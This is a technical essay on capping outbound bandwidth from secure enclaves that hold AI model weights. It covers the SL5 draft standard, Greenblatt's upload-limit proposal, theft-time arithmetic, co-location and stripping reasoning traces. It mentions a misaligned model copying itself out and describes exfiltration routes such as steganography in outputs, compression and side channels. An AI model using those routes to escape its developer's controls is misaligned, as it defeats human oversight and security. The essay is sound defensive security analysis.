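# Reducing the data that leaves a secure enclave around AI model weights

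## Why limit the data that leaves a model's data centre

An outbound limit is a cap on the rate at which data can leave the computers that hold an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Security researchers propose it as a defence against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights of a leading model fill a much larger file than the text it writes, so a connection just fast enough for the text might need months to carry the weights. How well the limit works therefore depends on how little data an AI company can send out and still operate. Several proposals would reduce that amount, and they differ in what the company gives up.

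A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for each possible next token, the unit of text it reads and writes (about four characters of English). The calculation consists largely of multiplication and addition across many layers, and the numbers the model multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, at great expense in chips and electricity, and they are then stored in an ordinary file. Anyone who copies that file can run the model on their own machines without paying to train it or being monitored by the developer. With some further training, they can often remove the model's refusals too.

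Security planners worry most about theft by states. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. One of their main cases is a company whose models are close to automating AI research, since a rival that stole such a model could use it to develop the next one. A misaligned model might also try to copy itself out of the data centre. They treat this as a form of insider threat, although their draft so far contains no measures specific to it.

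Against an opponent of that sort, it is prudent to assume that some defences will fail, and the size of the weights then helps the defender. Most secrets, such as a dissident's emails or a company's source code, are small enough to slip out quickly over almost any connection, so the defender has to keep the intruder out altogether or notice the copying as it happens. Model weights are much larger. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt describes an extreme case in which an attacker has completely taken over the servers that run the model but still cannot get the weights out over the network, because the building never emits enough data to contain them. This works even if nobody detects the attacker. The defender only has to control the number of bits on a cable, which is far simpler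 than securing every program on every server.

### Two meanings of "enclave"

A weight enclave is an isolated network in one building that holds the protected weights and every system that needs direct access to them. It consists of racks of servers, their storage and the cabling between them. Chip designers use the term "secure enclave" differently, to mean a walled-off part of a processor that can run a program or store a cryptographic key out of reach of the machine's own operating system.

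Thiergart and colleagues want protection both inside a weight enclave and at its boundary, the controlled connection between the enclave and whatever lies outside it. Inside, they require AI accelerators (the specialised chips that run models) to block the host computer from the memory where sensitive data sits, and to keep their keys in a secure element that the host cannot read. Someone who has taken over the server then cannot simply copy the weights out of the chip. These measures do not limit how much data leaves the building, so that limit belongs at the boundary.

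### The layout in the SL5 draft

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level of security described in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND mapped 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer, estimated how feasible each one was, and identified five levels of security for developers to aim at, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A system at the fifth level could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The Task Force is a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and draws on engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. It wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it has started with the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Its draft standard dates from March 2026 and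 was still at version 0.1 in June.

The draft describes three nested zones. The weight enclaves are at the centre. The research network (called the SL5 Network in the draft) surrounds them, and staff and less capable models work there without direct access to the weights. The outermost zone is the outside world. The research network is air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to the internet or any other external network.

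Where work happens depends on whether it uses the weights. Training, fine-tuning, inference (running the finished model to get answers) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) all use them, so they happen in the enclave, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run and nobody may program interactively. When an AI model devises an experiment, the model runs in the enclave, but the code it writes runs on confined machines in the research network and need not have passed a full human review.

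The research network can spread over several sites with encrypted links between them, but each weight enclave must stay within a single facility. No network link may join two enclaves directly, and anything too big for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This rule is a heavy burden for any company that trains one model across several sites.

A strict limit between the enclave and the research network is useful even though both are secured, because the research network is less secure. It includes more sites and runs less carefully checked code, so weights that reached it would be much easier to steal than weights in the enclave. Greenblatt had a different arrangement in mind, in which the limited connection ultimately serves customers over the internet. The same principle applies to both arrangements, but a commercial service has to send out the answers its customers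 buy, while the boundary in the SL5 draft has to carry the working output of a research company.

### A hardware limit, and how to live within it

The requirement is in control SC-7(10). Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an overlay, a set of additions, on Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's own text for the control requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of its systems, and to run exfiltration tests at intervals it chooses. NIST's accompanying discussion lists many techniques, such as inspecting packets and watching for unusual volumes of traffic, and most of them depend on telling a bad transfer from a good one.

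Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on the data flowing out of weight enclaves. Hardware enforces these "deterministic throughput caps", so they hold even when an attempted theft goes unnoticed. Each organisation would set its own cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, aiming to make a full copy take too long to be feasible. The draft gives no number and lists the choice of thresholds among its open questions. It also keeps the usual monitoring, including searches for steganography (messages hidden inside innocent-looking data), but the cap limits the loss if the monitoring fails.

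In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives a rough sketch of what such hardware might look like, noting that he is not an expert. The defender splits the light in the outgoing optical fibre so that several independent devices can each count the data. Some of the devices are made by unusual manufacturing processes, in case those made normally have hidden backdoors. The devices can be very simple, with a display for staff to read and no internet connection. The cable is physically limited to a slow data rate, so sending out a full copy of the weights would take a long time even if every counter failed. He adds that the defender must also allow for side channels, such as the timing of messages, which counting bits would miss.

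Thiergart and colleagues see two ways for an organisation to live within the limit. It can place the systems that handle a lot of data inside the enclave, so that their traffic never reaches the boundary; this is co-location. Or it can process the model's output inside the enclave and send out less of it. They give four examples of the latter:

- strip the "thinking tokens" from the model's responses, that is, the reasoning trace that the model writes while working towards an answer;
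- aggregate results;
- extract only the information that is necessary;
- send out a high-level plan for an experiment, and leave less capable models in the research network to carry it out.

All of this depends on an assumption, which Thiergart and colleagues state openly, that the protected model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where this does not hold, they say an organisation needs "alternative controls", which they do not name. The assumption covers only the outputs that have to leave, so a company's models can write far more text than the weights would fill, provided that most of it can stay inside. The comparison also needs a period of time, which the draft leaves to the organisation. Any steady output eventually exceeds the size of a fixed file, so the assumption must mean that the outputs stay smaller than the model for as long as the model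 is worth stealing.

### Where the idea came from

No one person seems to have invented the outbound limit. Greenblatt pointed to RAND's report for the general problem of defending weights, expected his own proposal to be well known already, and credited colleagues with several of its parts. He has since said that he thinks people invented it independently many times. He contributed detail and estimates of how likely it was to work. In the post for Redwood Research, he gave about a 25% chance that the scheme could, fairly cheaply, leave attackers no way to get the weights except by breaching the building's physical security. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. He made these guesses after spending, by his own count, 30 to 50 hours on the subject, and he had not had security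 experts review the post.

Greenblatt's post already contains both courses in the SL5 draft. He suggested that researchers who use the model heavily could work on servers beside it, and that chains of reasoning or rejected draft answers could stay inside. The draft adds plans for less capable models to carry out. However, his most important suggestion was to compress the text heavily with the help of a weaker model on both sides of the boundary, and Thiergart and colleagues do not list compression. They cite RAND's report but not his post, so it is hard to say whether the post influenced the draft or the ideas arose independently. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has meanwhile put a limit of this general kind into practice.

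RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, designed for companies to adopt within six to 12 months. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses the top security level. It sets out a strategy for purpose-built facilities that run trained models behind data diodes, devices that let data pass in one direction only. A diode that points inwards in effect sets the outbound limit to zero. But a model that answers questions has to send the answers out, so at least one channel must point outwards, and designers still have to decide how much data it should carry. RAND's researchers accept that limited connectivity and fixed software make such facilities unsuitable for general use, and recommend them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

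### How long a theft takes

The protection that a given limit buys comes down to one division:

**T = S / (c × f × B)**

Here T is the time an attacker needs to copy the weights over the network, S is the size of the weights, and B is the outbound limit. The compression factor c is how many times smaller the attacker can make the file before sending it, so c = 4 means that it shrinks to a quarter of its size. The share f, between 0 and 1, is the part of the link that the attacker can use for stolen data. Since c and f are multiplied together, an attacker who compresses the weights fourfold but can use only a quarter of the link needs as long as one who sends the uncompressed weights over the whole link.

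Compression helps the attacker. Greenblatt expects that anyone who can run code in the data centre could use it to shrink the stolen data by some constant factor. He is more optimistic about f, because genuine traffic occupies the link and an attacker who wanted to replace it would have to generate a huge amount of fake traffic over a long period, which would leave a lot of evidence. A less conspicuous method is to hide the stolen data inside real answers, by nudging the model's choice of words into a pattern that an accomplice can decode. Greenblatt doubts that this can be fast, because users would notice if the answers became strange. I find that less reassuring for a research network, where other programs may read most of what the model writes. A cautious planner would set f to 1 anyway, because the cap is meant to limit theft when detection fails.

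T has to be longer than the time the defender needs to discover the theft and cut the link or, if the defender never discovers it, longer than the time for which the model is worth stealing. Greenblatt also describes a way to make a slow theft harder than the formula suggests. A developer can regularly reshuffle the order of a model's neurons without changing what the model does. A thief who copies the file piece by piece over several months then ends up with pieces that do not fit together, unless he undoes each shuffle before sending, which takes effort and risks detection.

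### A running example

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. If outbound data is limited to 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), which is slow even for a home connection, at most 10.8 gigabytes (GB) can leave in a day. A thief who has the whole link and does not compress the file would need about 93 days to copy all of it.

A company might run all its AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own, behind that limit. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. The count covers the company's main internal platform, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, or its most-used one, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second without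 pause, at 4 bytes a token, together they would produce 6 megabytes a second, and the company would need a 48 Mbit/s link to send all of it out. At that rate, 1 TB could leave in under two days.

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights (S) | 1 TB | Assumption |
| Outbound limit (B) | 1 Mbit/s | Assumption |
| Attacker's compression (c) and share of the link (f) | 1 and 1 | Assumption |
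| Agents at work | 30,000 | Anthropic's figure for August 2026 |
| Writing speed of each agent | 50 tokens a second | Assumption |
| Size of a token | 4 bytes | Assumption, from about four characters of English |
| Time to copy the weights at 1 Mbit/s | About 93 days | Calculation |
| Link needed for everything the agents write | 48 Mbit/s | Calculation |
| Time to copy the weights at 48 Mbit/s | About 1.9 days | Calculation |

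The writing speed is the least certain of these numbers. Anthropic also counted more than a billion agent decisions in August, Mint reports, or roughly one decision per agent every 80 seconds. At 50 tokens a second, an agent would write about 4,000 tokens between decisions. A model that reasons at length could do this, but agents also spend time waiting for programs to finish, so the true average may well be lower. On the other hand, the example counts only text and leaves out logs, data sets and everything else that a research company transfers.

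On these figures, the agents write about 518 GB a day, half the size of the model. If every token has to leave the data centre, the assumption behind SC-7(10) therefore fails within two days. To stay under 1 Mbit/s, the company must cut the data it sends out by a factor of 48, which lets each agent send about one token a second.

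## Keeping data-heavy work next to the weights

A 1 Mbit/s link is far too slow to carry everything that 30,000 agents write, but it only has to carry the text that leaves the enclave. If the agents' work runs next to the weights, traffic inside the enclave can be as heavy as the work requires, and only the results leave.

Trimming the output risks discarding something that a researcher later needs. Co-location avoids this because a program inside the enclave can read every log and reasoning trace in full. The extra traffic inside the enclave doesn't help a thief, because the link out of the building gets no faster even if the machines inside exchange a million times more data.

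Incoming data does not count towards the limit, so a company can bring in training text as fast as it likes. However, Thiergart and colleagues require all external data to wait in a separate staging area while software screens it for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model.

### How much data each kind of work moves

In control SC-7(21), Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability as work that belongs inside the enclave. These tasks move very different amounts of data.

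Inference moves the least data across the enclave boundary, because the accelerators read the weights from their own memory and the inputs and outputs are mostly text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Assuming a high rate of 10,000 tokens a second per accelerator and two bytes a token, a group of 72 accelerators would need to communicate about 1.4 MB a second. That is very little for a data centre, but more than 11 times what a 1 Mbit/s link can carry. Inference has to run inside the enclave because it uses the weights, but running it there does not solve the problem of how much output leaves.

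Training moves far more data. A company usually trains a large model by running several copies at once, each on different text. Each copy calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to every weight. The copies must combine their gradients before the next step, or they would become different models. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model itself. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put it at 1.342 TB for a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, and they assume a step of about 10 seconds. One such gradient would take 124 days to leave over the 1 Mbit/s link.

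They also measured traffic between the machines in a small cluster of two machines with two accelerators each. It averaged about 1 GB a second during training and about 10 kB a second during inference, a ratio of 100,000 to one. They had a different purpose, which was to find out whether an inspector could use limits on the links inside a data centre to check that a company was not training a new model. The cluster was also much smaller and slower than anything a leading company uses, so the ratio is more informative than the absolute speeds.

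Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It involves the same exchanges for a shorter time and produces a new version of the weights, which needs the same protection as the old one.

Interpretability can produce even more data than training for each token that the model reads. As text passes through a model, every layer calculates a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. Researchers save these vectors and search them for patterns, for instance to find out where the model represents a person's name. Suppose that a model has 100 layers, that each vector contains 16,384 numbers, and that each number takes up 2 bytes:

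**16,384 × 2 bytes × 100 layers = 3,276,800 bytes, or about 3.3 MB per token**

The text of the token is 4 bytes, so the saved vectors are about 800,000 times larger. At 1 Mbit/s, sending out the vectors for one token would take 26 seconds, and a day's allowance would cover about 3,300 tokens, or a few pages of text. A study of a billion tokens would produce 3.3 million GB, about 3,300 times the size of the weights in the running example. Researchers can save fewer layers, but even a single layer produces 8,192 times as much data as the text. The finding from such a study might be a chart and a few paragraphs. This kind of study gains more from co-location than any other work on the list because it reads an enormous amount of data and has little to send out.

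### A middle zone for researchers

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests using three data centres. The inner one holds the weights and generates the text. The intermediate one is next to it and holds the servers that approved researchers use when they run the model heavily. The outer one sends answers to customers and connects to the rest of the world. He would restrict uploads from the inner data centre to both of the others, and also uploads from the intermediate one. He argues that for many types of research, the data never needs to leave a local network. A company could also offer subsidies to outside customers who use the model heavily if they do their work in the intermediate data centre.

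The two limits can differ. Suppose the link from the inner to the intermediate data centre runs at 48 Mbit/s, which is enough for everything the agents write, and the link out of the intermediate one runs at 1 Mbit/s. An intruder could copy the weights into the intermediate data centre in under two days, but would then need another 93 days to get them out. (These numbers come from the running example; Greenblatt gives none.) He concedes that the weights could still be stolen by someone who runs them in the intermediate data centre. He thinks a company might prefer this to other thefts, because it controls the accelerators there and could keep them few or slowly connected, leaving the intruder little hardware to run the weights on.

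A reader of the post objected that staff often want the data on their own machines. An employee might run automated tests that query the model thousands of times, then analyse all the answers in a notebook, a program for writing and running code a few lines at a time. Another might download the server logs. Greenblatt agreed that staff could account for a large share of the output, but he saw no particular reason for the total to be much larger than the weights, given some care with massive logs. If staff did dominate the traffic, he would move much of their work into the adjacent data centre.

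The first part of that reply looks weaker than it did in 2024, because the company's own agents in the running example write data equal to half the model's size every day. The second part still works if staff are willing to do their analysis in the adjacent data centre.

The objection is harder to answer in the SL5 draft, which has no middle zone. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding environments, which include notebooks, from the enclave. An analyst who wants to study a large log must either write the whole analysis in advance and submit it for approval, or export the log within the limit on outbound data.

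### What it costs to be inside

The ban is part of a wider rule that only tested and signed code may run in the enclave. The accelerators check the signatures, down to the small operations that make up a larger calculation. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this is not enough, because an attacker might combine several approved operations in an order that leaks data. They suggest having the chip's built-in software check the sequence, or fusing operations into larger blocks that the company has verified. They leave open whether such checks are feasible for the work that has to happen inside the enclave.

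Training and inference can probably tolerate these rules, since a company runs the same code for weeks. The rules would hinder interpretability research the most, even though it gains the most from co-location. A researcher exploring a model may write new analysis code several times a day, and each new piece would need testing and a signature. The company could reduce this burden by approving a general tool that accepts a narrow set of requests, such as "average this layer over these texts", though every option added to the tool gives an attacker something more to misuse.

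Moving more work inside also gives an intruder more to attack. Thiergart and colleagues want enclaves to contain only the minimum of software, and a log database or an analysis server adds a great deal. Physical security would also be much more expensive if dozens of researchers worked inside every day. Greenblatt imagines a building with a single entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves and staff work in groups of five who watch one another. He expects this to be affordable because maintenance staff would seldom need to enter. Researchers could work from elsewhere, but then their screen contents would cross the boundary, and continuous video of a busy desktop could fill a 1 Mbit/s link by itself.

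These costs explain why a company cannot put everything inside the enclave. They also expose a tension between two controls in the SL5 draft. Under SC-7(21), systems that do not need the weights operate outside the enclave. Under SC-7(10), a company may save bandwidth by placing systems with high data volumes inside. A server that analyses logs does not need the weights but handles a lot of data, so SC-7(21) would place it outside while SC-7(10) would allow it inside.

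Whether a system belongs inside the enclave depends on how much data it would draw across the boundary and whether the company can settle its code in advance. A fixed program that reads every reasoning trace and counts errors belongs inside, while a program that changes hourly and exchanges a few kilobytes with the model belongs outside. Systems that draw a lot of data and have constantly changing code are harder to place, and Greenblatt's intermediate data centre would suit many of them better than either zone in the draft.

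Experiments that AI models devise should run outside the enclave unless they need the protected weights. A model can write code far faster than people can test and sign it, so applying the enclave's rules to these experiments would bring automated research almost to a halt. Relaxing the rules would be worse, because the company would then be running unreviewed programs, written by a model that may itself be misaligned, on the machines that hold the weights. Sending the code out also uses little bandwidth. A program of 500 lines might take up 20 kB, which crosses a 1 Mbit/s link in under a fifth of a second, and traffic into the enclave is not limited, so the results can return freely. Thiergart and colleagues therefore have such code run in the research network. An experiment on the protected model itself, such as a new method of fine-tuning it, needs the weights, so its code has to go through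 approval.

### Training across several sites

Everything so far assumes that the work fits into one building. Companies increasingly want to train one model at several sites, because a single site may not have enough power or chips. The SL5 draft requires large transfers between enclaves to go by physical media, which makes this difficult, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that training across sites may be infeasible. They set this rule because they doubt that anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in series. They ask for evidence on this and offer one speculative way to work within the rule, which is to run reinforcement learning at several sites and exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

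Ordinary training could not work like this, because the copies exchange gradients every few seconds. But some methods need far less communication. The best known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). Each site starts from the same weights, trains alone for H steps, and then shares only the difference between its new weights and the ones it started from. A second optimiser treats the average of these differences as a gradient and uses it to update the common model, and the sites start again from there. Total traffic falls by a factor of H.

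*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) summarises results in which DiLoCo, with up to eight copies of a model, predicted text as well as standard training did. It also notes that researchers had paid little attention to how such models perform after fine-tuning. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) addresses part of that gap, reporting results comparable to those of standard training on text and vision tasks and no harm to what the model could learn in later stages. In this version, the sites do not wait for one another. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever sites are ready and gives more influence to sites that have processed more data.

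When Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained an 8-billion-parameter model on their two machines and synchronised them every 500 steps, the data passing between the machines fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a further reduction of up to 16 times compared with DiLoCo.

Even so, the outbound limit is too tight for these methods. A model with one trillion parameters, at 4 bytes per difference, would need to share 4 TB at every exchange. Sending a sixteenth of that, 250 GB, would take 23 days at 1 Mbit/s. Physical media can easily carry this much data, because a few ordinary drives hold 4 TB and a van can carry thousands of them.

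With a daily delivery, the sites would exchange updates only rarely. At 10 seconds per step, each site would take 8,640 steps a day, about 17 times as many as Sarbakysh and Moskvin allowed between exchanges. The journey would add a further delay. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team lets training continue during an exchange, but plans for the exchange to finish within two steps. If a courier needed six hours, the sites would have to wait or take more than 2,000 steps before the combined update arrived. None of these experiments shows that a large model would still train well after such long separations. Until one does, a company that accepts the SL5 rules should plan to do its initial training on one site.

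### Reinforcement learning by courier

Reinforcement learning is a better candidate, and it is the kind of training that Thiergart and colleagues had in mind. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Companies often divide this work between two groups of machines. One group runs the model to produce attempts. The other, the trainer, receives the scored attempts, updates the weights and sends them back. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *SparseRL-Sync* that the weights are usually by far the larger of the two transfers, at 1,342 GB per update for a model with 671 billion parameters.

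Most of those bytes are unnecessary. Hu and colleagues compared a 30-billion-parameter model before and after each update, under five versions of reinforcement learning, and found that more than 99% of the weights were identical. The trainer keeps a precise master copy at 4 bytes a weight, and nearly every number in it changes at each step. But the machines that run the model use a rougher 2-byte format, and most of the changes are too small to alter the rounded values. Miahi and Belilovsky (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, 2026) put the threshold at about 1/256 of a weight's size. Large steps make reinforcement learning unstable, so developers keep them small, and most changes fall below that threshold. The small changes build up in the master copy until they are large enough to alter the rounded weights.

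The trainer can therefore send only the changed weights and their positions, and the receiving machines end up with an exact copy. Hu and colleagues project that this would cut an update of the 671-billion-parameter model to about 31 GB. Miahi and Belilovsky cut an update of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB. They also applied the idea to DiLoCo, where several trainers share their weight differences, and cut what each trainer sends from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB.

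| Data to send | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Saved vectors for one token, 100 layers | 3.3 MB | 26 seconds |
| Changed weights only, 7 billion parameters (Miahi and Belilovsky) | 140 MB | 19 minutes |
| One trainer's reduced DiLoCo exchange, 7 billion parameters (Miahi and Belilovsky) | 1.77 GB | 3.9 hours |
| Changed weights only, 671 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues, projected) | 31 GB | 2.9 days |
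| Full weights, 671 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | 1,342 GB | 124 days |

Lower-precision formats make the updates smaller still. At 1 byte a weight, Hu and colleagues found that only 0.0655% of the weights changed in a step. If the same share held for the trillion-parameter model in the running example, an update with 4 bytes for each position and 1 for each new value would come to 3.3 GB, and the link could carry three a day. This extrapolates a long way from a model with 30 billion parameters, and the updates would use almost all of the link's capacity. But the estimate suggests that some reinforcement learning runs could synchronize their sites without a courier. The updates would have to pass through the research network, because the draft forbids a direct link between enclaves.

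A daily exchange also has to be frequent enough for the training to work. If the machines that produce attempts use old weights, the trainer learns from the behaviour of an outdated model. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommendation to let these machines fall no more than eight steps behind, and they used eight steps between exchanges when they tried DiLoCo with reinforcement learning. Their version matched standard DiLoCo on four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics problems. With one exchange a day, each of the eight steps would take three hours. That would be far too slow for short mathematics problems, but less of a problem for tasks that take an agent several hours, since a step then cannot finish much sooner anyway. The speculative example is therefore plausible for long tasks, but nobody in these studies tried anything like it. The slowest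 exchange they mention took 14 minutes on average, to send out new weights in a run across distant sites with a 32-billion-parameter model.

Small updates also help a thief who already has an older version of the model, because he needs only the weights that have changed since then. The formula for the time of a theft should then use the size of those changes instead of the size of the whole model. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier research in which a full course of reinforcement learning changed between 5% and 30% of a model's parameters. In the running example, that would be 50 to 300 GB of changed values, not counting the data that records their positions. A thief could move those values out in about five to 28 days, instead of 93 for the whole model. A company that loses an early version of its model should therefore tighten the limit on later ones.

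The courier is a risk too. A single 4 TB delivery carries as much data as the 1 Mbit/s link can send out in a year, and the link's limit doesn't apply to it. Its security depends on the encryption, whoever holds the keys and the people who handle the drives. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people for operations on the weights, at least one of them with the highest clearance. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt would let only staff leave the building, except perhaps when the finished weights are moved from a training site to the site that runs the model. A company could guard one such journey very heavily, but guarding one every day would be much harder, and an attacker who missed the first delivery could try again the next day.

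## Removing reasoning and intermediate results before output leaves

Co-location keeps traffic between machines away from the boundary, but people and programs outside the enclave still need the output the model writes for them. In the running example, sending out every token takes 48 Mbit/s, but few readers want every token. Someone who asks a model to fix a bug wants the corrected code and perhaps a sentence about the cause, and will rarely read the 3,000 words in which the model considered and rejected five other causes. A company can therefore run a program inside the enclave that cuts the output down before it reaches the boundary. The program seldom changes, so it can easily meet the enclave's rule on signed code.

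### Four ways to send out less

The simplest operation is to remove the reasoning trace. A reasoning model writes its trace before its answer, with markers separating the two, and the program passes on only the answer. If the trace has 2,700 tokens and the answer 300, then 12 kB enters the program and 1.2 kB leaves. The program doesn't have to interpret the text, but it works only if the model keeps its reasoning between the markers. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, notes that a model can also reason by writing out its steps in the answer. The program would let those steps through.

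A company can also generate several answers and release only the best, which is known as best-of-N sampling. If a model writes 16 answers of 500 tokens each, a scoring program receives 32 kB, but only 2 kB leaves the enclave. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt credits this idea to Beth Barnes and adds that the company should store every answer and probably have another AI monitor them. Best-of-N sampling saves bandwidth only if the company would otherwise have sent out all 16 answers; a company that would have generated only one sends out as much as before but gets a better answer. The scoring has to happen inside the enclave, which is easy with a fixed set of tests and much harder when people choose the answer.

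Aggregation reduces the output far more, because no individual answer has to leave. Suppose a company tests a new model on 10,000 questions and the model writes 2,000 tokens on each. The scoring program reads 80 MB of text and sends out a 2 kB table of results by subject. Over a 1 Mbit/s link, the full text would take 11 minutes to send, while the table takes 16 milliseconds. The answers stay inside, but somebody will usually want to look at a few of them. For example, a researcher who finds that the chemistry score has halved will want to know which questions the model got wrong, and the table only gives results by subject.

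Extraction suits tasks that need every answer but only a small part of its text. The outside program sends its question with a form, which might have fields for the machine that failed, whether the fault is in the disk or the network, and the model's confidence. A program inside the enclave checks the answer against the form and passes on only those fields. This might reduce an explanation of 1,000 tokens, or 4 kB, to 40 bytes. Every field needs a maximum length, because an unlimited comments field would allow the whole explanation to leave.

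### Referring to text that stays inside

Text kept inside the enclave is often needed again, usually first by the model itself. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that many coding agents follow. The model reasons, calls a tool such as a program that edits files, reads the result and reasons again, until it has finished the user's request. In each round, the model also reads the text of the earlier rounds, including its reasoning. If that reasoning never left the enclave, nobody outside can send it back in for the next round.

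Greenblatt proposes keeping such text in the data centre and giving it an identifier. A later request can then be to continue from item 48,213, or to return the second-best answer to an earlier question, and a program inside looks up the text. Identifiers add almost nothing to the outbound traffic, since four bytes can number more than four billion items. In Greenblatt's proposed scheme for compressing answers, the outer data centre assigns an identifier to each query before sending it in, so the identifier only has to come back with the answer.

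Storage is cheap as well. If nine tokens in ten stay inside, the agents in the running example leave behind 467 GB a day, or about 170 TB a year, which would fit on nine 20 TB hard disks without backups. Keeping an agent ready to continue immediately costs more, because the intermediate calculations a model saves for text it has already read take up scarce accelerator memory. Yuan and colleagues found that agents reused saved calculations for between 84.6% and 99.5% of their input. When they ran too many agents at once, the figure fell from about 98% to between 16% and 26%, and each agent wrote up to 66% more slowly. A company can rebuild a paused task from its stored text, but the model has to redo the calculations.

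Greenblatt worries mainly about complexity. The store needs an index, rules about who may retrieve what, and a deletion policy, all of which add software to the enclave. The store itself is also worth stealing. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect because a rival could use them for distillation, which means training another model to imitate the original.

Some of the stored text will still have to leave. Greenblatt would make an exception for reasoning that a monitoring AI flags for further review. In the running example, if reasoning makes up 90% of tokens, it amounts to 43.2 Mbit/s. If the monitor flagged 1% of traces and the company sent each one out in full, reviews alone would need 0.43 Mbit/s, or 43% of the 1 Mbit/s limit. To avoid this, reviewers would have to work inside the enclave, or the monitor would have to select a few sentences to send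 them.

### Hidden reasoning in current products

Removing the reasoning trace is already routine in commercial products. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the full trace and give customers a summary instead. The paper quotes OpenAI's documentation, which states that reasoning tokens "are not visible via the API" (the connection through which customers' software uses the model) but that customers pay for them as output. According to Google's documentation, the price of a Gemini response likewise covers both output tokens and thinking tokens.

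Even the summary of a model's reasoning may be missing. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The API never returned the raw trace, and the summary was empty in 7%, 20% or 50% of cases, depending on how the researchers set up the task. Not every developer hides the trace. Wang and colleagues built their datasets from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, which they could not have done with OpenAI's hidden traces.

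*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says developers withhold reasoning traces because the traces are long and sometimes speculative, and because a competitor could use them for distillation. This explanation comes from university researchers rather than the developers, and neither motive concerns bandwidth. The products show that a company can separate reasoning from answers on a very large scale and that customers will pay for the answers alone, but not that any developer adopted the practice to protect its weights.

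Hiding text from a customer is also easier than keeping it in one building. A provider could copy every hidden trace to a logging system in another city without the customer noticing. Those copies would count toward an outbound limit just as visible text does, so a company that already hides its reasoning might still have to reorganise its logs.

### How much of the output is reasoning

Providers charge for hidden tokens, so they report how many there were, and researchers can compare that number with the count of visible tokens. Wang and colleagues print the record of one call to OpenAI's o4-mini, in which 2,624 of the 2,950 tokens (89%) were used for reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning tokens often outnumbered answer tokens by ten to one or more, both for OpenAI's models on mathematics problems and for DeepSeek-R1 on several kinds of task. Customers have to trust OpenAI's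 counts, and Sun and colleagues were designing a way to catch providers that inflate them. But anyone can check the ratio for DeepSeek-R1 by counting the tokens in its reasoning traces.

If nine in ten tokens stay inside the enclave, the company in the running example needs a 4.8 Mbit/s link instead of a 48 Mbit/s one. A thief using the whole link would then need about 19 days to copy the uncompressed weights, up from just under two. That is a substantial gain from a very simple program, but the link is still nearly five times as fast as the 1 Mbit/s limit.

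Removing the reasoning reduces output more on mathematics problems than on some other tasks, however, because mathematics problems take a long time to solve and have short answers. On the human rights cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* reported averages of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens and 1,000 to 1,300 visible ones, so reasoning made up between 57% and 78% of the total. More of the output is visible because a legal assessment has to set out its argument.

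The amount of hidden reasoning depends as much on the model as on the task. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that an unusually large share of the reasoning by xAI's Grok-4 was hidden when it answered questions about space and position. On the economics exam, several models that the researcher had labelled as capable of reasoning returned no hidden tokens under a plain request, while a few others returned many thousands. One reply was a single number, produced after several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning.

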